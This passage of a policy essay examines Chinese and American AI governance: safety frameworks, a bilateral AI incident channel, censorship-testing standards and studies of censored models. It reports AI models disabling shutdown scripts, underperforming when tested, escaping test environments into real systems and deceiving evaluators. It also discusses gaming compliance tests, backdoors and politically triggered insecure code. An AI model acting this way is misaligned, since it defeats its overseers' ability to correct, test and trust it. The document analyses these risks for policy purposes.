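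Rivals have sometimes helped each other avoid nuclear accidents. Around 1960 American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a warhead. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. But when Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with similar controls in the 1990s, the United States gave them none, according to Cunningham. China probably developed its own locks, perhaps with Russian help.

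In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding explains this difference partly by the technology. The early locks were simple, so the Soviet Union could benefit just from hearing about them. Later locks were tied much more closely to the warhead's design. Scientists could not teach a rival to build them without long personal contact, which risked giving away other secrets. Governments allow such contact only if the scientists on both sides have had time to build trust. American and Russian scientists built that trust in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories had also begun to cooperate, but this collapsed at the end of the decade after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

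Some AI safety methods are easier to share with a rival than others. A developer can describe a test for deception in a few pages, but showing a rival how it trains a model to follow instructions might reveal much of what makes the model useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also favors shared protocols, along with research on how to verify what each side is doing.

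If China led, it would have to decide how much to share with the United States. It would have the same reason to help as the Americans had in 1962, since an American system that escaped human control would also threaten China. But it would have the same worry that helping might let a rival catch up, and its habit of secrecy would make technical exchanges harder. The two countries' nuclear scientists already have less contact than they once did. NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met near Beijing that July.

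## What Beijing has said and ordered about loss of control

In September 2024, the Chinese government began to warn in writing about losing control of AI. Its warnings have since become more specific, but most are in documents that companies do not have to obey.

### Three safety frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from National Technical Committee 260, which writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The first edition, in 2024, said future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second edition, in 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of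 control one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Those passages were about what AI might do one day. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity published in September, also describes faults that have already appeared. A model pursuing a task may take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, and may even deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities and refuse users' instructions. The committee's examples, taken from industry reports, include models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

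The committee names no companies, but its last example resembles a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated that intrusion with the help of a Chinese model. Chinese developers have the problem too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The preface warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn to improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of this progress. Few government documents have been as direct about this danger.

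These warnings are a small part of a long list. The committee identifies 17 inherent risks, meaning weaknesses in the models, algorithms, data and computing systems, and only one is a model that defies its operators. Seven concern data, such as badly labeled training examples. Another is that foreign countries might cut off the supply of chips and software, which is more a trade dispute than a safety problem. The committee also covers autonomous behavior under the risks of using AI, warning that agents with a legitimate task might launch cyberattacks that nobody ordered.

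The framework's priorities are unclear. One sentence in its statement of principles calls promoting innovation the "first priority," gives development and safety equal weight, and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal, so a company could cite it to defend almost any decision.

None of the three editions is law or sets penalties, and the stated aim of the latest is to build consensus on good practice. Their guidance may still become binding later, because Committee 260 also drafts national standards, and Beijing can make a standard compulsory, as it did in 2025 for the labeling of AI-generated content.

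### Guidelines for agents and a missing law

The CAC and other agencies went a little further in May 2026 with guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The term probably refers to more ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a company's files and ignores requests to stop, rather than to AI escaping human control altogether.

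Chinese companies have good reason to take such guidelines seriously, because the agencies that issue them can make business difficult for them in many other ways. But a duty to improve is hard to violate, since a developer that has taken almost any step to improve can claim to have complied. Chinese guidelines of this kind also usually leave penalties to other laws.

China has no general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, but left it out of its 2025 plan. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 says the state will strengthen its monitoring of AI risks, but does not specify what developers should test for. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Enforcement of any such law is therefore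 probably some way off.

Beijing is generally willing to regulate AI. Within months of ChatGPT's release, it wrote rules on what chatbots may tell the public about politics, and those rules have been binding since 2023.

### Who would do the testing

Rules about loss of control would require people who can test for it. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other states. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Several of them have expertise, and the association gives foreign scientists someone to talk to. But it has no known power to inspect a company or hold back a model.

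The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government office with its own testers, but it too has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and anticipate that outside researchers will audit open models, according to The Straits Times. Neither provision helps much when a company keeps a model private and does not want it examined.

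Under this arrangement, an engineer in Hangzhou who found that a model was sabotaging its tests would have no specialized safety agency to report it to. The obvious choices would be the CAC, whose main experience is in policing the internet, or the city government, which may have invested in the company.

### Xi's sentence and Chen's six risks

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control." He made the same point in Washington in September. In Shenzhen in November, he told President Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

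Chinese officials treat the leader's phrases almost as instructions, and the third framework repeats this one nearly word for word. A scientist who wants money for safety research can now quote Xi in the application, which may be more useful than all three frameworks. But the sentence leaves unclear which humans should have control and what anyone must do to keep it, so a ruler who wanted AI to obey only him could say the same thing.

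Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described the dangers at greater length in a September essay for the CAC's magazine. In Cowhig's English translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), he begins by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition, then sets out Xi's views, including that innovation should be the driving force and security the baseline. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six main risks in the essay. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes the following kinds of danger.

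| Danger | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|
| Political rumors and online agitation | "Hostile forces" using chatbots and automated accounts |
| Cyberattacks on vital infrastructure | Countries and organizations with advanced AI |
| Spying and data leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users |
| Loss of access to foreign technology | Governments that restrict exports |
| Weak regulation | AI developing faster than laws and ethical standards |
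| Changes in warfare | Armies that use algorithms to direct strikes |

The first four dangers come from hostile or rival foreigners, or from unnamed enemies. None of the six involves an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. Only the first directly concerns party rule, but Chen describes it in the strongest terms, as a threat to the country's "political, institutional and ideological security." A newspaper summary might omit a passing remark about runaway AI, but probably not a main heading.

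Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French translation of the essay with commentary, concludes that the party worries most about keeping political control. That may be right, but Chen's essay is weak evidence of what the whole leadership thinks. His ministry catches spies and protects the regime, so he would probably focus on those threats when writing about any technology. The head of an American intelligence agency might list similar threats, though without the ideology.

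Chen also proposes a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. It could be useful against misalignment if it had access to developers' internal tests. If it only searched the internet for foreign propaganda, it would miss a model that was deceiving its developer.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Beijing dismissed such calls, Rao reports, and the state newspaper Global Times described Anthropic's appeal as a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese technology executives mostly kept quiet, according to Le Grand Continent.

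This is weaker evidence of indifference than it may seem. China is behind, and Anthropic also wants tighter export controls that would keep China behind. Even a Chinese official terrified of losing control of AI could refuse a slowdown that would preserve an American lead, especially if the company proposing it had argued for that lead.

If China were ahead, a general slowdown would preserve its lead, so this objection would disappear. American politicians would have more reason to suspect a trick. Beijing's answer today is therefore a poor guide to what it would do as the leading AI power, although it might still refuse if it expected to gain more by continuing.

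### An incident channel with no known users

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials there also discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, although *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as obstacles.

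Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two almost identical statements. The White House replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," a term Trump prefers, and scheduled the next talks "by" November rather than "in" November, as in the Chinese statement.

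In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what China and the United States might discuss in their November AI talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said only that the two countries planned to take up concrete issues. The commentary itself suggests that the two sides could agree on which kinds of model behavior count as serious loss of control, which incidents each country must report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report. These are sensible questions, and they address the technical problem more directly than anything in China Daily's account of Chen's essay.

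U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the U.S.-China AI dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

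Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on basic safeguards, a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's report. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they went beyond the 2024 Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

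Caixin's opinion article on what the countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a note on November 24 that the follow-up talks were due that month. It remains unclear whether the talks took place or whether the channel is in use. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to attend the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they would have another opportunity to discuss the talks and the channel.

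Even over a working channel, each government can share only what it knows. In the earlier example of a report that had to pass five levels, news of an AI failure reached the ruler 33% of the time. If he then passed on half of what he heard, Washington would learn of about one failure in six. Similarly, the White House could not share news of failures that American companies had not reported to it.

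Governments also leave communication channels unused when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident might be even more awkward to discuss, because a useful warning could reveal how a secret model worked. Beijing has a reason to say little in the AI talks because, Chow reports, former American officials have recommended them partly for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

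### Washington in the same months

In public statements, Xi Jinping has taken loss of control more seriously than Donald Trump has. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took "a more measured tone" in Washington, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump has mainly wanted to protect the American lead, and he had already revoked President Biden's order on sharing safety test results.

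His administration's position is less consistent than his remarks. Bessent says Trump himself ordered the dialogue with China, and Bessent's interest in testing models before deployment suggests that someone in Washington thinks they are dangerous. Whether a leader dismisses a danger or warns about it in public, his statements may not match what his officials do.

American states have gone further than either national government. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fines can reach $1 million, a small sum for these companies, but the reporting duty is more specific than anything in China's frameworks. A month before the law took effect, Trump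 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A US president who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is imaginary cannot easily stop California from legislating against it. If Xi thought the same, it is hard to imagine Zhejiang province, where several leading Chinese AI companies are based, passing a law that contradicted him. But if Xi became convinced of the danger, the same lack of opposition would let him impose one rule on the whole country.

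### Real concern or useful language

Some evidence suggests that the concern is real. Committee 260 wrote about loss of control in 2024, two years before American executives called for a slowdown and before the current talks began. Its descriptions have become more technical with each edition. A regime concerned only with impressing foreigners or with dissent would have little reason to explain how a model can spoil a safety test.

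Other evidence suggests this language is useful to Beijing for different reasons. The committee published its third framework as a single document in Chinese and English, so it clearly wanted foreign readers. The framework promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as an authoritative forum for international rules. Warnings about AI also make Xi look responsible compared with a president who dismisses them, and at home they can justify closer supervision of technology companies.

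Both could be true of different people. The engineers who helped draft the framework may fear misaligned AI, while the minister of state security may fear foreign chatbots. Xi may worry about both, or he may have approved a sentence about human control because nobody could object to it. The documents give good reason to think that Chinese technical officials understand the danger, but much weaker evidence of what the top leadership would sacrifice to avoid it.

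The calculation used earlier for a cheering crowd also shows why statements count for so little. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Xi is seriously worried about losing control of AI. If a worried leader would make speeches like his 95% of the time, and an unworried one seeking a good reputation would make them 80% of the time, hearing the speeches raises the estimate only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

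Now suppose that a worried leader has a 50% chance of imposing compulsory tests for loss of control within the next two years, and an unworried one a 10% chance. A 50% estimate that the leader is worried would rise to 83% if the tests were imposed, and fall to 36% if the two years passed without them. These percentages are guesses, but an action that an unworried government would rarely take is stronger evidence of worry than a statement that almost any government would willingly make.

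### Acts that would be harder to fake

Compulsory tests would be the easiest of these steps for Beijing to take. Regulators already review chatbots before companies offer them to the public, so they could add tests for deception and resistance to shutdown without building a new system. But a developer can pass a weak test without having solved the problem it is meant to detect. The tests would be stronger evidence that Beijing is concerned about misalignment if they also covered models used only inside a company.

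A delayed release would be stronger evidence if the model was politically reliable and commercially important, but outsiders would need to know the reason for the delay. Chinese developers also miss release dates because they lack chips, and a government could describe such a delay as caution. The most convincing case would be regulators holding back a finished model, stating which test it had failed, and letting a foreign competitor take the lead in the meantime.

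Beijing could also publish incidents involving Chinese models, naming the developer and giving enough detail for others to learn from them. The examples in the third framework are anonymous. A government that reported an embarrassing failure at Alibaba or Moonshot would be giving up some prestige for the sake of safety, rather than collecting material for propaganda by publicizing only American failures. The first serious report through the incident channel would be similar evidence, although the public might never hear of it.

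Secrecy makes the absence of such acts harder to interpret. China may already test its most capable models for loss of control in a government laboratory and keep the tests secret, perhaps because the models have military uses. China would then be safer than it looked, but other countries could not verify the tests, and Chinese engineers outside the laboratory could not learn from the results.

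## Political-content rules for Chinese AI models

Chinese AI developers can ignore most of what the central government has written about loss of control, but they must obey its rules on what chatbots may tell the public. The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The government created these rules mainly to control information, but they also give it some of the powers it would need to stop a misaligned model.

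### What the law requires

Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values," an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms China's image or undermines national unity. Political censorship is only part of the article, which also covers pornography, false information, discrimination, copyright and privacy.

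A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, the internet regulator. Almost any general chatbot fits that description, so registration works much like a license. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and tell the authorities. Inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from, how workers labeled the data and how its algorithms work.

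Most penalties come from other laws. Since January 2026, the highest fine under the Cybersecurity Law has been 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. Regulators can also suspend a service, which would probably hurt a large company more than a fine.

An earlier, stricter draft required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the draft also included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, which the final version dropped. Beijing was evidently willing to soften even rules that protect the party, most likely to avoid slowing its AI companies.

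The Interim Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally without registering it. This exemption is better suited to controlling dissent than to addressing misalignment.

### The test a provider must pass

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, sets out how to assess a model. Committee 260 (TC260) wrote it before writing the AI safety frameworks. A revised version with the same title, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the police ministry.

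Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offenses such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine. The list does not include models deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown.

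The provider has to build its own testing materials, including a library of forbidden keywords and several question banks.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, such as a website | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
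| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly updates |
| Model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The question banks need monthly updates. The keyword library must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The question bank for risky answers must have at least 50 questions for each of these 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14.

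Refusing more questions helps a model pass the first refusal test but makes it more likely to fail the second. A provider could easily pass the first by blocking every question that contains the word "Tiananmen," but the model would then also refuse harmless questions, such as when the square opens. Under the second test, it can refuse at most 15 of 300 permitted questions, which must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. The model therefore can't refuse all political questions and has to learn which answers the authorities accept.

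It is unclear how strictly providers must follow the numbers. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, although the drafters wrote this one to support registration. Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in its main text. The other figures are in an appendix "for reference." The translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, doubt that the state can enforce the stricter measures on companies that compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

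Under the 2024 version, a provider could assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it assessed itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also questioning models directly before approving them.

### From training data to the user's screen

The rules affect a model at several stages, starting before training. If more than 5% of a foreign news site's articles are unacceptable, the developer may not use any of the site, even its sports reports. The developer must also filter the data it does collect, using keywords, software that classifies text, or human reviewers. A separate standard covers training data in more detail. In a note to its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*,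 CSET points out that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model by giving it examples or scoring its answers. The 2025 standard makes the safety of a model's answers one of the main measures of quality during training. It defines these answers as the model's raw output, before other software processes it, so a developer cannot reach the 90% pass rate just by putting a filter around an uncensored model.

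Developers still need filters. Software must check what users type, and providers must suspend people who keep entering forbidden material. The 2024 version set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. If a model runs on a phone, the phone needs its own security module, with a keyword list that updates over the internet.

Some stages are easier to undo than others. A company's online filter no longer applies when a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere. The effects of data filtering and fine-tuning stay in the model unless someone retrains it, so they also reach users in Europe or Africa.

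### How the rules could help with misalignment

China's leaders already have a list of services, officials with a legal right to ask technical questions, and companies that are used to waiting for approval. If the leaders became convinced that the next generation of models was dangerous, they could stop registering new models within days. Of the four steps to averting a disaster, the rules mostly help with the last, because they give companies practice in obeying.

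Complying with the rules also gives companies practice in changing how models behave. Developers have to find unwanted behavior, train it away and check for it again after important updates, and they would deal with many forms of misalignment the same way. But American developers do much the same to stop their models from explaining how to make nerve gas, so this practice gives China no obvious advantage.

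One directly useful clause in the 2025 standard requires developers to check their models regularly for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. For example, a programming model might write safe code until it sees a certain company's name. Methods for finding backdoors, like those for finding secret loyalties, could also help find goals that a model acquired by accident.

TC260-003 also addressed loss of control in one sentence, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It included no test for these behaviors. The document came out about half a year before Committee 260's first safety framework. The 2025 standard, which has more official status, dropped the sentence and left the subject to the voluntary frameworks.

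### Why a dangerous model could pass

Under the current rules, the imaginary model described earlier that shut down when told to would fail because it talked freely about 1989, while the one that hid its abilities and tried to escape would pass because it repeated the party's positions.

Adding escape and deception to the list of risks would not be enough to fix this, because the test measures how often a model gives a bad answer. That is reasonable for censorship, since one rude remark about a leader does little harm. But suppose a model tries to deceive its operators once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would catch it with probability

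1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

Even if the test caught one attempt, the model would score 99.9%, far above the required 90%, though a single failure may be too many when the risk is loss of control. Testers would also need to give the model tools and a task and watch what it did, not just read its answers.

Another weakness is that developers may train on the test. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and the provider writes the bank. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 70% of new questions. Its developer trains it on 1,400 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, until it answers 99% of those acceptably. In a random sample from the whole bank, it will score about

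(0.7 × 0.99) + (0.3 × 0.70) = 90%.

The model passes even though it still gives unacceptable answers to 30% of the new questions that users ask. Questions from CAC officials would help expose this if the developer had not seen them. The provider also has some freedom in judging its own model's answers, much as local officials could decide which deaths counted toward their ceilings.

Critics of such rules also worry that a grader sees only the answer, so a model that has adopted a rule gets the same score as one that has learned what graders like to see. Every developer that trains models by scoring their answers has this problem. It may be worse in China because the approved answer is sometimes false, and the model may have learned the truth from its training data. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for telling people something its data don't support. Experiments could test whether a habit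 learned on a few political subjects spreads to others, such as the model's reports on its own behavior.

The rules also require staff to update the keywords every week, review each piece of safety training data and monitor the service. This does a lot of harm to safety if the same people would otherwise have studied deception by AI models. But a company can hire content reviewers who know little about machine learning, so the rules may take very little of its alignment researchers' time. A bigger problem could be that managers come to think of "safety" as whatever gets a product registered, and consider the job done once the product is registered.

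### The American order on "woke AI"

Democracies also have rules about what AI may say. In November 2025, French prosecutors began looking into Holocaust denial by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because such denial is a crime in France. The closest American parallel is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order is hardly neutral itself, since its one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

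| | Chinese rules | American order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those offered to the public in mainland China | Those that federal agencies buy |
| Before release | Security assessment and registration for most chatbots | Nothing, though agencies ask for documents before they buy |
| Political judgments | Must not conflict with core socialist values | Allowed if the user asks for them or can easily see them |
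| Main exemption | Research and internal use | National security systems |
| Heaviest penalty | Fines, suspension of the service, prosecution if a crime is involved | Loss of the contract and part of the cost of replacing the model |

Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. A company that rejects the order's principles loses federal customers but can keep selling to everyone else, while a Chinese company that rejects core socialist values loses its home market. The order may still affect more than contractors. At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A developer with one main model may also prefer to change it for everyone rather than maintain a separate version for the government.

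In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. They may also ask whether the vendor changed a model to comply with a foreign government's rules, such as China's. The instructions expire after two years unless the budget office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticized them in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves, a weakness the Chinese test shares.

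In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, proposed a stricter version that required contractors to "ensure" their models were unbiased. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the agency could have tested models without warning, with secret questions. This would have been a better test than China's, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that publicly objected to parts of the proposal, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

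The final clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. If it ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor can be charged at most 25% of the order's value for removing the model. The Pentagon, which has its own procedure, sent its buyers a memo on October 20 reminding them that the White House directives are mandatory and giving them sample contract language, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

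Both governments softened their rules after publishing a draft. American companies could also sue over a contract, or wait for an election that might bring a president with different views on bias. Chinese companies can lobby, and some helped write the testing standard, but none can publicly argue that a chatbot should be free to criticize the party.

The American rules could also distract developers from misalignment, or reward models for merely looking neutral. But one requirement in the GSA clause has little to do with ideology. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or limits on its behavior. If a contractor noticed that an update made a model more likely to work around its restrictions, the agency using the model should hear about it. The clause does not protect a hospital or bank that uses the same model.

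## Experiments on politically censored models

Censorship would make losing control of AI more likely if training a model to give approved answers on politics also made it less truthful about its own behavior. Researchers have measured the censorship in detail, and a security company has found one worrying side effect. But nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training a model to follow a party line and then checking whether it deceives people about anything else.

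### Refusals, omissions and false answers

A censored model can refuse to answer, leave out important facts or state something false. False statements are closest to the deception that safety researchers fear, since a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Completely inaccurate answers ranged from 8% for BaiChuan to 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan refused the most but was the least inaccurate of the Chinese models, so refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a model's answers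 are inaccurate.

Some inaccurate answers only avoided the subject, while others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have been trained to give a false answer, or it may have guessed because its training data contained little about him.

Some of Pan and Xu's results suggest that China's rules caused the difference, though they do not claim to have shown this. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adds experimental evidence by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They were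 also more likely to refuse requests that would mobilize people, even peacefully and in support of the government.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering, censors political topics even without the company's online filters, so some of the censorship is in the model itself. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a version of R1 on Amazon's servers answered questions about China much as other companies' models did. Two studies of "R1" may therefore involve systems that behave differently.

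Party-line answers also spread to questions about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. The models answered questions about food and geography normally, except when asked about Taiwan, so the effect seems limited to political topics. The study tested each question once per language, through a service whose hosts may add their own instructions.

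### State media in the training data

A model can also repeat the party line because its training data contains a lot of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found it in 1.64% of all documents and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. The share can also be high in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at 17.8% of Uyghur web data.

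To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained one copy on Chinese-language news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three became more favorable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

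This is the closest published design to the missing experiment, because it changes only the political content of the training data. But Waight and colleagues asked the models only political questions, so they did not test for deception on other subjects. Training on propaganda may also harm a model's honesty less than training it to give approved answers. A model that has seen only the party's account of an event is misinformed when it repeats that account. Training a model to deny facts it has already learned is closer to training it to lie.

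### What censored models know

Some Chinese models can state the facts they usually deny. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, and the treatment of the Uyghurs. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models each question ten times. The smaller model correctly gave 26% of the relevant facts across its ten answers. It gave 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty that didn't mention the censored topics, so it must already have contained the facts.

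The models could also tell when their own answers were false. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as if another model had written it, the Qwen models judged its truth nearly as well as an uncensored American model did.

Training a model to be honest about other topics made it more honest about politics, so training it to be dishonest about politics might make it less honest about other topics. But Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat examples also made the model more honest about politics, though by less. Any further training may weaken the censorship, in which case the result is little evidence about honesty in general.

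### Insecure code for Tibet

The best-known evidence of a side effect outside politics is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the model's instructions. One version had no description of the client, and the others added a short, irrelevant one, such as "run by Uyghurs." Another language model scored the security of all 30,250 answers. A person also scored 85 of them, and in that sample the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

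According to Lawfare, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description of the client, compared with 16% for a Western open-weight model. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

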